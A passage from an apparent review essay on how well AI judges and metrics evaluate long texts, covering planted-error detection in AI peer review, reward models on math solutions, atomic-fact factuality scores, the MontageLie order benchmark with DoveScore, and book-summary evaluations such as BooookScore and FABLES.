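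*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports detection of faulty reasoning separately from other kinds of error. In a single pass, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the planted reasoning errors, such as circular arguments and missing cases in proofs. A system that used the same model to read one passage at a time, with a running summary of the paper so far, found 70%. The system also raised detection of false claims from 67% to 83% and of flawed experiments from 67% to 85%. Detection of small edits to formulas barely changed, at 46% and 47%. So the summary helped most with errors that a reader can find only by remembering earlier parts of the paper.

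The formula edits were the hardest to catch, even though a reader can often spot them within a single equation. A judge that relied only on local cues should have found them easiest, so this result counts against a simple version of the local-cue explanation. However, a changed subscript is also much less conspicuous than a false claim. The study measured only how many planted errors the reviews caught, not how many of their other criticisms were wrong.

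AI reviewers still fail to notice some missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. This resembles the missing costs in the bus report. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, so a user would have to find the real errors in a long list. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

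### Noticing a flaw and giving it enough weight

Most of these studies check whether a review mentions an error, not whether the error lowers the paper's score. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the effect on the score. They took experiments from published machine learning papers, wrote each one up as a proposal of about 1,050 words, and made a second version with one flaw in the experiment's design. In some flawed versions, the experiment no longer measured what the claim was about. In others, the compared methods differed in a second way, so the result couldn't show which difference mattered. The edit typically changed only 2% of the text.

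When the models saw both versions, Claude Opus 5 chose the sound one in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. In the more relevant test, the models scored each proposal alone from 0 to 100, using 1,000 of the pairs. Opus 5 scored the sound version higher in 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

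Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark. Human validators' judgments suggest that about 86% of the pairs are valid. A perfect judge that got all of those right and half of the others would score 93%. The researchers also removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models, which lowers every judge's accuracy. Even so, Opus 5 was well short of 93% on texts much shorter than a full paper.

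The models often recognised the flaw but did not treat it as decisive. Ebadian and colleagues looked at pairs where a model chose correctly in only one presentation order, and had another model check the explanation for the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted flaw in 92% of these explanations, yet preferred the flawed proposal when the order was reversed. When explaining wrong choices, the models sometimes praised the flawed version for being more specific or for following standard practice. Specific detail is a local cue, and here it seems to have outweighed a fault in the argument. Telling the models that one version was flawed improved their accuracy on difficult pairs.

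This is similar to the result for the stories about the cheeseburger-eating vegetarian, where a contradiction showed up in models' internal states but hardly affected their ratings. The models in the newer study are far stronger and stated the fault in words, but it still didn't reliably determine their verdict.

So the claim that automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning is out of date for the best models. Whether a broken argument reliably lowers a long paper's overall score is still unknown, because none of these newer studies repeated that part of Dycke and Gurevych's experiment. They also didn't test the most recent models. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of planted errors in medical physics calculations and raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct ones. These were single calculations, mostly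 with large errors, so the result is weak evidence about long arguments. Advanced proofs are a harder test. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) reports that frontier models still missed critical errors in them, and that models that were better at writing proofs were not generally better at checking them.

### Reward models and chains of reasoning

A mathematical solution is a small example of a text whose parts depend on each other. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion can leave the rest of a proof locally valid but globally unsound. Developers score such solutions with outcome reward models, which give one score to the whole solution, and process reward models, which score each step in light of the steps before it.

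Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the input to four reward models of both kinds. They deleted the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. In other tests, they paired the solution with a different question or changed the numbers in the question. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Changing its numbers had a larger effect, especially on simple word problems. Leaving only the final answer also changed the scores a great deal.

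The researchers also measured how the edits affected best-of-N sampling. A small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an outcome reward model picked one after reading the edited input. Without selection, the Llama model was right 24.8% of the time.

| What the reward model read | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% |
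| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is internally coherent and don't really understand the problem. The evidence is mixed. A solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, so a model can often reconstruct a deleted question. Selection became useless when the reward model was given the wrong question, so it was sensitive to whether the question and the solution matched. This match is a relation between separate parts of the input, though a fairly easy one to check.

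The results for half-solutions are more informative about whole texts. Selection by a reward model that read the full solution raised accuracy by 10.4 points over no selection. The gain was 7.8 points when the model read only the first half and 7.4 when it read only the second. It therefore achieved about three-quarters of its usual gain without seeing how the two halves fit together, which shows that a reward model can be quite useful for selection without checking that connection. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the connection when it read the whole solution, because good solutions tend to be good in both halves.

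None of these edits put an invalid step into a solution, so they don't directly test whether reward models notice broken reasoning. *PRMBench* (2025) tests this with 6,216 items that include faults such as circular logic and inconsistent steps. It labels individual steps, so a judge can't succeed by checking only the final answer, as it can on the reasoning items in Long-form RewardBench.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on correct and incorrect steps separately. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model recognised 95% of the correct steps but only 31% of the incorrect ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 83% and 58%. The reward model GenPRM had the opposite bias, recognising 52% of correct steps and 74% of incorrect ones. A single average would hide these differences, as it would for the S and R measures from the first section.

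Agrawal and colleagues argue that models tend to accept wrong steps because of their training data. In PRM800K, a widely used training set, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the solutions are correct throughout, because a single wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. A model that scores each step separately can therefore do well in training by accepting most steps that look plausible.

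To fix this, they trained the reward model on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same earlier steps, one right and one wrong. Many of the wrong steps came from later in the same solution. Such a step may be correct in itself but comes too early, like the recommendation on page 2 of the bus report, so the model can reject it only by considering what the solution has already established. This training reduced the share of incorrect steps that the model accepted on PRMBench from 69% to 47%.

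Accepting wrong solutions also limits what best-of-N sampling can achieve. Suppose a share p of the solutions are correct, and a reward model accepts all of these along with a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of samples grows, the probability of picking a correct solution approaches:

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 30% of the solutions are correct and the reward model accepts half of the wrong ones, at most 46% of the solutions it accepts will be correct, however many the writing model produces. Rejecting some correct solutions is less harmful, because producing more solutions can make up for it.

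Process reward models also fail the part of the two-sided test that uses harmless edits. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) reordered steps that didn't depend on each other and added steps that only restated earlier ones. The reasoning remained valid, but the scores of five reward models often changed. Even before these edits, the correlation between correctness and the score from one of the models, Math-Shepherd, was only 0.38. If about half the solutions were correct and the scores were normally distributed, a correct solution would outscore an incorrect one roughly 72% of the time. These reward models are small, and mathematical solutions are much shorter than reports, so the figures don't directly apply to long prose.

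## Long-form factuality: true statements in a misleading order

Most measures of factual accuracy in long texts check each statement by itself, unlike process reward models, which score each step of a solution based partly on the steps before it. Checking statements separately works well for finding false ones, but a text can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true.

### Splitting a text into facts

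A one-page biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so labeling the whole text "true" or "false" isn't very informative. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that even a single ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

They therefore score a text in three steps:

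1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. For each fact, the system retrieves passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether the source supports the fact.
3. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all facts.

For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" contains two claims. The first is true and the second is false (she won two), so the sentence scores 50%.

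When people checked the biographies by hand, at about $4 per biography, ChatGPT scored 58% and a search-based system from Perplexity scored 71%. For each writing model, the best automated version of the check came within two percentage points of the human figure. But these figures are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and the automated verdicts on single facts are less reliable.

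FActScore works best on biographies, which consist almost entirely of checkable facts. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the method to other topics. It rewrites each extracted fact to make sense on its own (for instance, replacing "he" with a name), drops facts that seem irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google Search.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracts everything, including opinions and trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with details such as time and place. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can resolve references. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

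*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that trivial claims can inflate the factuality score. If 10 of a text's 20 claims are true, it scores 50%. Adding 20 trivial true claims raises the score to 75% without correcting any of the false ones.

FActScore also ignores how much a text covers, so a short text with a few safe facts does well. SAFE and VeriScore correct for this with a formula called F1@K:

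P = S / N, R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

N is the number of claims, S is the number of supported claims, and K is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on coverage. A response with 20 supported claims out of 25 has P = 0.8. If K is 40, R is 0.5 and the final score is about 0.62. The score depends heavily on the choice of K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. R measures only quantity, so with K = 40, any 40 supported claims would earn full marks on coverage, whether or not they are the ones a reader needs.

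Checking facts separately made long texts manageable because the model compares one statement with a few passages at a time, and the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the text. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts on average. Checking 35 facts separately takes 35 checks, while checking how every pair of them relates would take 595.

Checking statements separately also shows which ones are wrong, unlike a single overall verdict, but it takes more computation and time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and 100 seconds, to check a response of 14 sentences. Researchers still use VeriScore, for instance in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), where it is the main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

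### Why order cannot change the score

Suppose a text contains n facts, and sᵢ is 1 if the source supports fact i and 0 if it doesn't. The score is:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The order in which numbers are added doesn't affect their sum, so reordering the facts doesn't change the score. It doesn't change F1@K either, because F1@K depends only on S, N and K.

This argument assumes that the model extracts the same facts from both versions. However, moving a sentence may change whom "he" refers to, and a text may state the order explicitly, as in "The council cut the timetable after ridership fell." A fact-checker can find that order to be false if the extraction preserves it. But the score doesn't reflect order that a text implies without stating, even though readers usually assume that events happened in the sequence in which a text presents them, and often that the earlier events led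 to the later ones.

The flaws in the bus report from the first section would barely lower its score in a fact count. Moving the recommendation ahead of its evidence adds no false fact. The missing costs don't lower the score either, because there is no statement about them to check. Changing "fell" to "rose" creates a false fact, but if the report has 200 sentences with 4.4 facts each, the score drops by only about 0.1 percentage points.

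Min and colleagues recognised some of these limits. They warn that FActScore may not suit texts with intentional or implicit deception, and they give an example of a text whose facts could all be true although it omits an essential part of the story. It is a short biography of Mary I of England that accurately reports that she lost her place in the line of succession but never explains how she regained it and became queen.

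True facts can also add up to a false text if they are about different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models for biographies of people who share their names with other Wikipedia subjects. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure, but a reader would think both belong to one man. Wikipedia supports each fact, so the biography scores 100%.

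Chiang and Lee's corrected measure groups the facts that a reader would attribute to one person and checks each group against a single person's Wikipedia page. For the two models that often mixed people up, scores from human annotators were 8% to 16% lower with this measure than with FActScore. Nobody planted these errors, so misleading combinations of true facts also occur in ordinary model output, at least when the sources describe several people with the same name.

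### MontageLie

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested the effect of order directly. In its opening example, Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes to the cinema with John. The misleading version keeps every statement true but puts the cinema trip first, so that it seems to have provoked Mike to hit her.

The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 items, 637 from book summaries and 666 from television recaps. Each item has a source text (part of a book or a transcript, averaging about 4,200 words), a true summary written by a person, and four misleading versions of that summary. To make the misleading versions, GPT-4o-mini first split the true summary into a chronological list of events. A program then rearranged the list to reach a chosen inversion share, the proportion of event pairs in the wrong order. Finally, GPT-4o-mini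 wrote a new text from the rearranged list, one event at a time. At each step it was told that the next event happened after everything so far, and to continue naturally without unnecessary transitional phrases.

The four difficulty levels correspond to four ranges of inversion share. At the easy level, 80% to 90% of the pairs of events are reversed, so the story runs almost backwards. At the extreme level, only 5% to 15% are reversed. In a summary with ten events, 36 to 40 of the 45 pairs are reversed at the easy level and 3 to 6 at the extreme level.

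The rewriting is meant to smooth the broken transitions that can reveal ordinary reordering. Two annotators, one of them an author of the study, checked the misleading versions of 50 items. They found that, depending on the level, 96% to 100% differed in meaning from the true summary, 98% to 100% kept the events intact, and 94% to 98% read smoothly.

Zheng and colleagues then used several measures to score how well each summary matched its source. The table gives each measure's AUC-ROC, the probability that a true summary scores higher than a misleading one, where 50% is chance. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with the source. AlignScore is a trained model that checks each sentence separately. The last column is for GPT-4o-mini, which judged the whole summary against the whole source.

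| Level | Pairs reversed | FActScore | ROUGE-1 | AlignScore | GPT-4o-mini, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 68.8% |
| Medium | 55–65% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Hard | 30–40% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 56.3% | 58.6% |
| Average | | 50.5% | 54.0% | 56.6% | 64.2% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as the formula predicts. GPT-4o-mini did 14 points worse when it checked facts separately, as part of FActScore, than when it read the whole text. The model and the texts were the same, so the difference must come from the procedure.

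GPT-4o-mini's 64.2% was the best result among the existing measures, but its lead over chance may not come entirely from order. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and still reached 54% at every level, so the misleading summaries must differ slightly from the true ones in word choice, probably because a machine wrote them. AlignScore's results were also nearly the same at every level, so they don't seem to reflect order either. But GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 10 points as the proportion of reversed pairs shrank, as one would expect from a judge that responds to order.

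Even so, this doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini followed the whole sequence. When a story runs almost backwards, most neighbouring events are reversed too, so a judge could notice this by comparing two adjacent sentences with the source. A better test would be to swap the two halves of the event list before the rewriting, as with the ten-paragraph essay earlier, because this leaves nearly all neighbouring events in order.

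The AUC-ROC may also understate how well the judges detect misleading order, because it usually compares every true summary with every misleading one, including those about other stories. Suppose scores followed a normal distribution across stories, and a judge always scored a misleading summary half a standard deviation below the true summary of the same story. The judge would rank every same-story pair correctly, but its AUC-ROC would be only about 64%. GPT-4o-mini's result is therefore compatible with a small but consistent penalty for misleading order or a larger but erratic one.

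Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the true summaries using a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, while keeping the meaning. The judges scored both versions similarly. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but the two-sided test also requires judges to respond to harmful changes, and these judges responded only weakly.

The benchmark has further limits as evidence about long texts. The sources are fairly long, but the summaries average only 259 words. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the lies and judged them, so any preference for its own style would have lowered its score. The judges also received a general prompt about consistency with the source and, as with the planted contradictions, might have done better if asked about the order of events.

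The other whole-text judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the study included no frontier model. Within the Qwen3 family, the average rose from 50.9% for the smallest model to 63.5% for the largest, so much stronger models may well do better. Nobody appears to have published MontageLie results for newer models, so the 64% is not an estimate of what current judges can do.

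### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues propose a measure called DoveScore, which adds order to the fact count. A language model first sorts the facts into event facts, which happen at some point in a sequence, and descriptive facts, such as a person's appearance, for which order doesn't matter. It checks all of them against the source, then lists the correct event facts once in the order of the source and once in the order of the summary. The score is:

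DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

S_E is the share of event facts that are correct, S_D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are event facts. The order score, S_EO, is 1 minus the inversion share.

Consider an invented article about a bus route with four descriptive facts, such as the length of the route, and these six events:

1. The council halves the timetable.
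2. Waiting times double.
3. Ridership falls.
4. The operator reports a loss.
5. The operator raises fares.
6. Passengers protest.

A misleading version presents events 4, 5 and 6 before events 1, 2 and 3. The council now seems to have cut the service because the operator was losing money, and passengers seem to have left because of the higher fares. All ten facts are still true, so a score based only on counting facts is 1.0.

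The swap reverses 9 of the 15 pairs of events, which makes the order score 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. Six of the ten facts are events, so α = 0.6. The total is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

On MontageLie, DoveScore averaged 65.3%. This is 14.8 points better than FActScore with the same underlying model, so taking order into account clearly helps a method based on separate facts. But it is only one point better than asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text. With 1,303 true summaries, sampling error is roughly a point at each level, so this lead may not be real. At the extreme level, DoveScore scored slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini, at 57.9% against 58.6%.

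Most of the shortfall must come from mistakes in the individual steps or from true summaries that aren't chronological, rather than from the formula. If the true summaries were all chronological and every step worked perfectly, the formula would give each true summary a score of 1.0 and each misleading one a lower score, for an AUC-ROC of 100%. Zheng and colleagues single out the sorting step as critical and underexplored. It involves finding the order of events in a source of several thousand words, which requires much of the same long-range reading that is difficult for whole-text judges.

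Errors in fact-checking can also hide small changes in order. If only two neighbouring events in the bus article switch places, one of the 15 pairs is reversed and the score falls from 1.0 to 0.96. If the checker wrongly rejects one true event instead, the score falls to 0.90. One checking error therefore lowers the score more than twice as much as the reordering, which may explain why DoveScore does so poorly at the extreme level.

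A more basic difficulty is that a truthful text can present events out of chronological order. A news article about the bus route might open with the loss, the fare rise and the protest, and then explain that the trouble began months earlier, when the council halved the timetable. This article mentions the six events in the same order as the misleading version. If the sorting model follows the order of mention, the truthful article also scores 0.64. To score it correctly, the model has to use phrases such as "months earlier" to work out the sequence a reader would infer.

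DoveScore also has the inversion share's weakness of counting every reversed pair equally. It covers only the order of events in time, not the order of an argument, so the bus report's early recommendation would not affect the score.

### Relations and omissions

Another way to make fact counts sensitive to structure is to keep the relations between facts when splitting the text. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE's extractor had taken from model responses and found 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete facts had lost a condition. For example, one response predicted a large fall in the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted fact left out that condition. The extractor also missed an average of 1.24 statements about time or cause per response, while extracting 24.5 facts.

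VeriFact uses three language models to find such gaps and then repairs them, for instance by adding a fact that states the missing causal relation. This reduced the number of missing facts by 37%. The search starts from words in the original text that no extracted fact covers, so it can recover a relation expressed by a word like "because". It probably can't detect the false relations in MontageLie, which the texts imply only through the order of their sentences.

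Later methods also preserve stated relations. The splitting procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores omitted relations of time, cause and comparison. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches details such as time, cause and sequence to each fact as separate qualifiers, so a fact with a wrong date still gets partial credit. The final score is still the share of supported units, so reordering the units doesn't change it.

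TriQua's scores correlate at about 0.9 with human scores on ChatGPT's biographies. But both scores are shares of supported facts, so the correlation can't show whether TriQua is sensitive to the order of those facts. Some benchmarks for judges have the same limitation. In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024), for example, experts chose the better of two answers by how much of a reference answer's key information each one contained. A judge could agree with those experts perfectly without considering how the answers were organised.

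There may be no general way to split a text without losing something. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the claim states.

Omission is a related problem. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, study half-truths, which are factually correct claims that mislead by leaving out context. Their system compares a claim with the available evidence, infers what the claim is meant to suggest, and estimates whether the omitted information would change that impression. Adding it to existing fact-checkers improved their F1 score on half-true claims by up to 16 points. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) applies a similar idea to news previews that are accurate but give a different impression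 from the full article. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write out the missing fact so that a misinformation detector can use it.

These methods find an omission by comparing a text with outside material that contains the missing information. Noticing that the bus report leaves out costs requires a different check, which starts from the report's conclusion and needs no outside source. A list of separately verified facts doesn't show which facts the conclusion depends on.

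## Book-length summaries and stories

To check a summary of a novel, a rater has to know the novel, and few do. The books in most of the studies below average between 100,000 and 190,000 tokens, so paying people to read them is expensive. Until recently, models couldn't process books this long all at once. In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 could process about 8,000 tokens at a time.

Using famous books doesn't solve the problem, because models may have learned about them in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), for instance, compares summaries that models write from the full text with summaries they write from training alone. Researchers have therefore either judged summaries without referring to the book or looked for people who had already read a newly published book.

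### Coherence errors in narrative summaries

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, judged machine-written summaries of books and films without the originals. Three crowdworkers rated the overall coherence of each of 100 summaries from 1 to 5. Their agreement was only 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 for short news summaries in an earlier study. The ratings correlated slightly more with the number of language errors (−0.34) than with the number of coherence errors (−0.26), and hardly at all with abrupt changes of scene. This suggests that people, too, rely partly on local cues when they rate the overall coherence of long texts.

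Annotators then went through each summary a few sentences at a time and marked seven types of error. Four concern coherence:

- a new character appears without an introduction
- the text refers to an unknown event or object as if the reader knew about it
- the scene changes abruptly
- a statement contradicts an earlier one

The other three are repetition, ungrammatical or nonsensical text, and unclear pronouns. Crowdworkers agreed much better on whether a short segment contained a coherence error (0.69) than on the overall ratings.

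Goyal and colleagues also damaged book summaries to test the automatic measures that most researchers used at the time. ROUGE-1 compares a summary with a human-written one by shared words, ROUGE-2 by shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L by shared word order. BERTScore compares them by similarity of meaning.

| Text scored | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written summaries | 41.9 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 0.51 |
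| The same with sentences shuffled | 41.9 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 0.51 |
| The same with half the sentences repeated | 44.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 0.49 |
| Only names and common word pairs | 42.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 | 0.26 |
| Other human-written summaries | 45.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 0.53 |

The paper concludes that shuffling and repetition don't lower a summary's ROUGE or BERTScore. Shuffling sentences can't affect ROUGE-1, because it doesn't change which words a text contains. The conclusion is a little too strong for ROUGE-L, which fell by 1.5 points after shuffling, almost twice the gap between the machine-written and human-written summaries. But all these differences are small, and a meaningless list of names and word pairs beat the real summaries on ROUGE-1, so such scores can't be used to tell whether a summary is coherent.

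A model trained on these annotations found 73% of the sentences with coherence errors, while one trained to spot a wrong next sentence found 27% at the same precision. This supports the earlier doubt about the shuffle test, that recognising artificial disorder is a different skill from recognising the faults writers make. A version of the first model that also had to name the type of error identified 74% of unintroduced characters but only 1% of contradictions. Goyal and colleagues blame the small number of contradictions in the training data. Contradictions are probably also harder to find, since a model can spot an unintroduced character by checking whether the name has come up before.

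### BooookScore

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, turned this kind of annotation into an automatic score. They collected 100 recent books and had GPT-4 summarise them in two ways. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately, then merges the summaries until one is left. In incremental updating, it reads the chunks in order and revises a running summary.

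Four annotators, working without the books, marked every confusing passage and wrote a question explaining the confusion. The researchers sorted the 1,193 annotations into eight types. The last two columns give the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Error type | What confuses the reader | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place lacks necessary context | 7.3 | 3.7 |
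| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | The time or perspective jumps suddenly | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Salience | A detail contributes nothing to the main plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Language | The grammar is wrong or the wording ambiguous | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistency | Two parts of the story conflict | 1.0 | 1.0 |
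| Duplication | The summary repeats information | 2.1 | 1.2 |

To compute the score, GPT-4 judges one sentence at a time. Each prompt contains the definitions of the errors, two annotated example summaries, the full summary under review and the sentence to judge. GPT-4 either reports no confusion or names the error and writes a question about it. For a summary S with n sentences:

BooookScore(S) = (number of sentences in which GPT-4 finds no error) / n

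A 40-sentence summary with four flagged sentences scores 90%. When Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to annotate a whole summary at once, its annotations included many trivial questions and agreed poorly with human judgments.

To validate the score, annotators judged whether each flagged passage was really confusing. They accepted 78.2% of GPT-4's flags and 79.7% of those made by other annotators. By this measure, GPT-4 was about as precise as a person.

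However, precision doesn't measure how many errors a judge misses. If a summary contains 20 errors and a judge flags five passages, four of them correctly, its precision is 80% but it has missed 16 errors. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this. They did find that average scores based on GPT-4's flags were close to those based on human flags (82.4 and 82.1 for updating, 90.8 and 89.4 for merging). GPT-4 therefore flags about as many sentences as a human annotator, though they may be different sentences. It flagged more omissions than people did and fewer duplications.

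BooookScore measures some global structure. GPT-4 is given the full summary when it judges each sentence, and it has to check the earlier sentences to recognise that the summary hasn't explained who "a mysterious man" is. But contradictions make up only a small part of the score. Every flagged sentence also counts equally, so a contradiction that ruins the plot lowers the score of a 40-sentence summary by 2.5 points, as much as one ambiguous word.

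A larger limitation is that the judge is never given the book. A fluent summary of *Hamlet* in which the prince forgives his uncle and becomes king could score 100%, and so could one that spends 35 of its 40 sentences on the first act. The omission types cover only things that the summary mentions without enough explanation, so leaving out a main character entirely doesn't lower the score. Deleting the four confusing sentences from the 40-sentence summary could even raise its score from 90% to 100%.

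Chang and colleagues looked closely at summaries of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family. When Claude 2 read the book in chunks of 88,000 tokens, it left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the end. Across all 100 books, this setup scored 90.3 with merging and 90.9 with updating, among the highest scores in the study.

The readers preferred merged summaries for structure (59% to 35%) and updated ones for detail (83% to 11%), and were nearly split overall (54% to 44% for merging). Chang and colleagues found that these overall preferences did not correlate with BooookScore.

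### Checking summaries with people who had read the book

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether summaries of 26 recent novels were true to the books. Five models summarised each novel, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, following FActScore's split-and-check method. Fourteen people who had already read one or more of the novels for pleasure labelled the claims and explained each decision. They could also consult the text. Checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

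Readers judged 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and 69% for Mixtral, an open model. Of the 205 unfaithful claims the researchers analysed, 39% were about the state of a character or relationship and 32% were about events. Another 11% misstated causes or effects, and 11% were broad statements about the book, such as calling a mostly linear story non-linear. Refuting about half of the 205 required indirect reasoning. For example, one summary described a character as under pressure from his father to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get his son his dream job.

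Kim and colleagues then had models check 723 claims about seven of the books. Readers had labelled 654 of the claims faithful and 69 unfaithful. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of claims with a given label that the checker correctly identifies. The last row shows the scores calculated for a checker that labels every claim faithful.

| Checker and evidence | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
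|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, passages chosen by readers | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, passages found by keyword search | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 |
| Accept every claim | 0.950 | 0 |

The high scores on faithful claims mean very little, since accepting every claim would score about as well. Claude's 0.582 on unfaithful claims is about what a checker would get by finding 40 of the 69 and wrongly flagging 29 faithful ones. Giving a model the whole book worked much better than giving it selected passages, even passages that readers had chosen as evidence. Some claims can't be supported by a short passage. One reader remarked that a proper citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

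The readers also commented on each summary as a whole and raised problems that checking claims one by one can't measure. They complained of missing information in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and of faulty chronology in 33%, although 91% of its claims were faithful. For the other models, they complained of missing information in 65% to 85% of summaries and of faulty chronology in 36% to 62%. More summaries may have had these faults, because the readers commented freely and might not have mentioned every fault.

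At least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries also gave too much weight to the end of the book, as Claude 2 had done with the family novel. A summary of about 600 tokens has to leave out nearly everything in a novel, so what it includes is one of its most important properties.

### Later work on faithfulness and emphasis

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tests checkers more strictly. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, and a model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got 55.8% right, although people found the task easy. On average, models got 59.8% of pairs right when one sentence of the book was enough to judge the claims, and 41.6% when they had to reason about the whole book. *CLIPPER* (2025) uses the same scoring rule on claims about 479 older novels,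 because the rule makes a model less likely to get credit for a correct answer reached for the wrong reason.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, made answers easier to check by asking questions that each concern one passage of about 4,000 tokens. Models answer them after reading the whole novel. When GPT-4o checked these answers against the full novel, it agreed with experts on 52.9% of sentences, barely better than chance. A checker that also used GPT-4o but read only the relevant passage agreed with them on 91.6%. This method depends on knowing which passage each question came from, and a claim about how a character changes over the course of a novel can't be traced to a single passage.

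Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, instead use the intermediate summaries that a model writes before the final one. Their system checks each claim in the final summary against the texts the model used to write it, then against the texts behind those, and so on back to the book, so it can show at which stage an unsupported claim probably entered. They tested it on summaries of 22 of the FABLES books, among other texts, and it detected unsupported claims better than the existing methods they compared it with. It still checks each claim independently, so it doesn't address omissions or proportions.

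In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) measured emphasis by matching each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes and counting the sentences about each chapter. They compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found that the models emphasised endings more than the Wikipedia editors did. The bias that readers noticed in 2024 seems to persist in newer models. Wikipedia's proportions aren't necessarily the right ones, but this method can detect a lopsided summary even if every sentence in it is true and clear.

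### Three ways of judging a novel

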